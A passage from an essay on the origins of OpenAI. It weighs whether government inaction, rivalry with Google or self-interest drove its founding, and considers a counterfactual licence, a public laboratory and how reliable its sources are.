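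In China, a private laboratory seems instead to have encouraged government action. Ritchie and colleagues write that the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo helped drive Chinese investment in AI and gave impetus to the government's plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. When Musk forwarded a newspaper article about the plan in July 2017, he warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with his three-stage path. Here government action, rather than inaction, gave OpenAI's founders another argument for turning to profit.

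### If Obama had proposed a licence

The explanations lead to different predictions about what would have happened to OpenAI if Obama had asked Congress in June 2015 to require a license for anyone training a significant machine intelligence, with safeguards like those in Altman's March proposal.

| Explanation | Would OpenAI still have begun? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Failed appeals | Probably not, or not with Musk | Musk would have had the response he says he wanted. |
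| Rivalry with Google | Yes | Google would have obtained a licence and kept DeepMind. |
| Industry's money and talent | Yes, or another company like it | The best researchers and computers would still have been in companies. |
| Self-interest | Yes | A licence would have left the prize just as large, and might have kept out later competitors. |

Altman's words favour the last three. He had already promised Musk that the project would support regulation, so a licence would not have deterred him. Congress would also have needed time. Its much weaker bill for an advisory committee was introduced more than two years after the first appeals, and then failed. In December 2015 the founders would have faced a proposal that might never become law, while Google's work continued.

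The best objection to this conclusion is that OpenAI depended heavily on Musk. He had promised to make up any shortfall in the $1 billion, and he was working hard to recruit people. If a licence had satisfied him and he had put his money elsewhere, Altman might have started something smaller or nothing at all. But Musk's messages about DeepMind in 2016 suggest that he worried as much about who would control general AI as about how carefully they would build it, and a licence would have addressed only the second worry.

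A licensing law strict enough to forbid private companies to build general AI could have changed the outcome, because OpenAI could not legally have pursued its stated aim. None of the founders asked for such a ban, and a government that expected general AI to be decades away was unlikely to pass one.

A public laboratory would have been a more serious alternative, because it would have given researchers somewhere other than Google to work. It could have started with ten researchers at the $175,000 that Brockman was offering in November 2015. Their salaries would have totalled $1.75 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of federal spending on AI research. Several people gave up much higher pay to join OpenAI because of its mission, so a public laboratory with the same mission might have attracted some of them.

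A public laboratory probably would not have satisfied OpenAI's founders. Altman had written that spring that the government had lost the trust of the technology industry, and Musk did not want any single institution to control AI. By the end of 2018 Musk thought a serious competitor to Google needed "billions per year", more than the government had spent on all its AI research in 2015. A small public laboratory might have taken OpenAI's place in 2015, but doing so at the scale OpenAI later needed would have required an extraordinarily large public programme.

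### Who has judged the question

Scholars seem to have written little that tests the claim directly. Most accounts of OpenAI's origins come from journalists, a biographer and the founders themselves. The biographer, Isaacson, is also a professor of history, but he based this part of his book largely on interviews with Musk. He describes the meeting with Obama and then the approach to Altman, without stating that the first led to the second.

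The litigants are more useful as a source of documents than as reliable narrators. OpenAI chose the emails it published to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, and Musk's lawyers chose theirs to show a betrayal. Neither side needed to show what the government had failed to do, so either may have left out relevant messages. The draft of Altman's letter on regulation would be especially valuable.

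Ritchie and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, come closest to a scholarly treatment of this question. They describe the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI and the government's focus on immediate problems such as bias in the same short history. They attribute DeepMind's founding to the commercial promise of new research and mention OpenAI as part of an international conversation about safety. They do not present either lab as a response to government inaction, but their subject is British regulation, so they had no particular reason to look for such a link.
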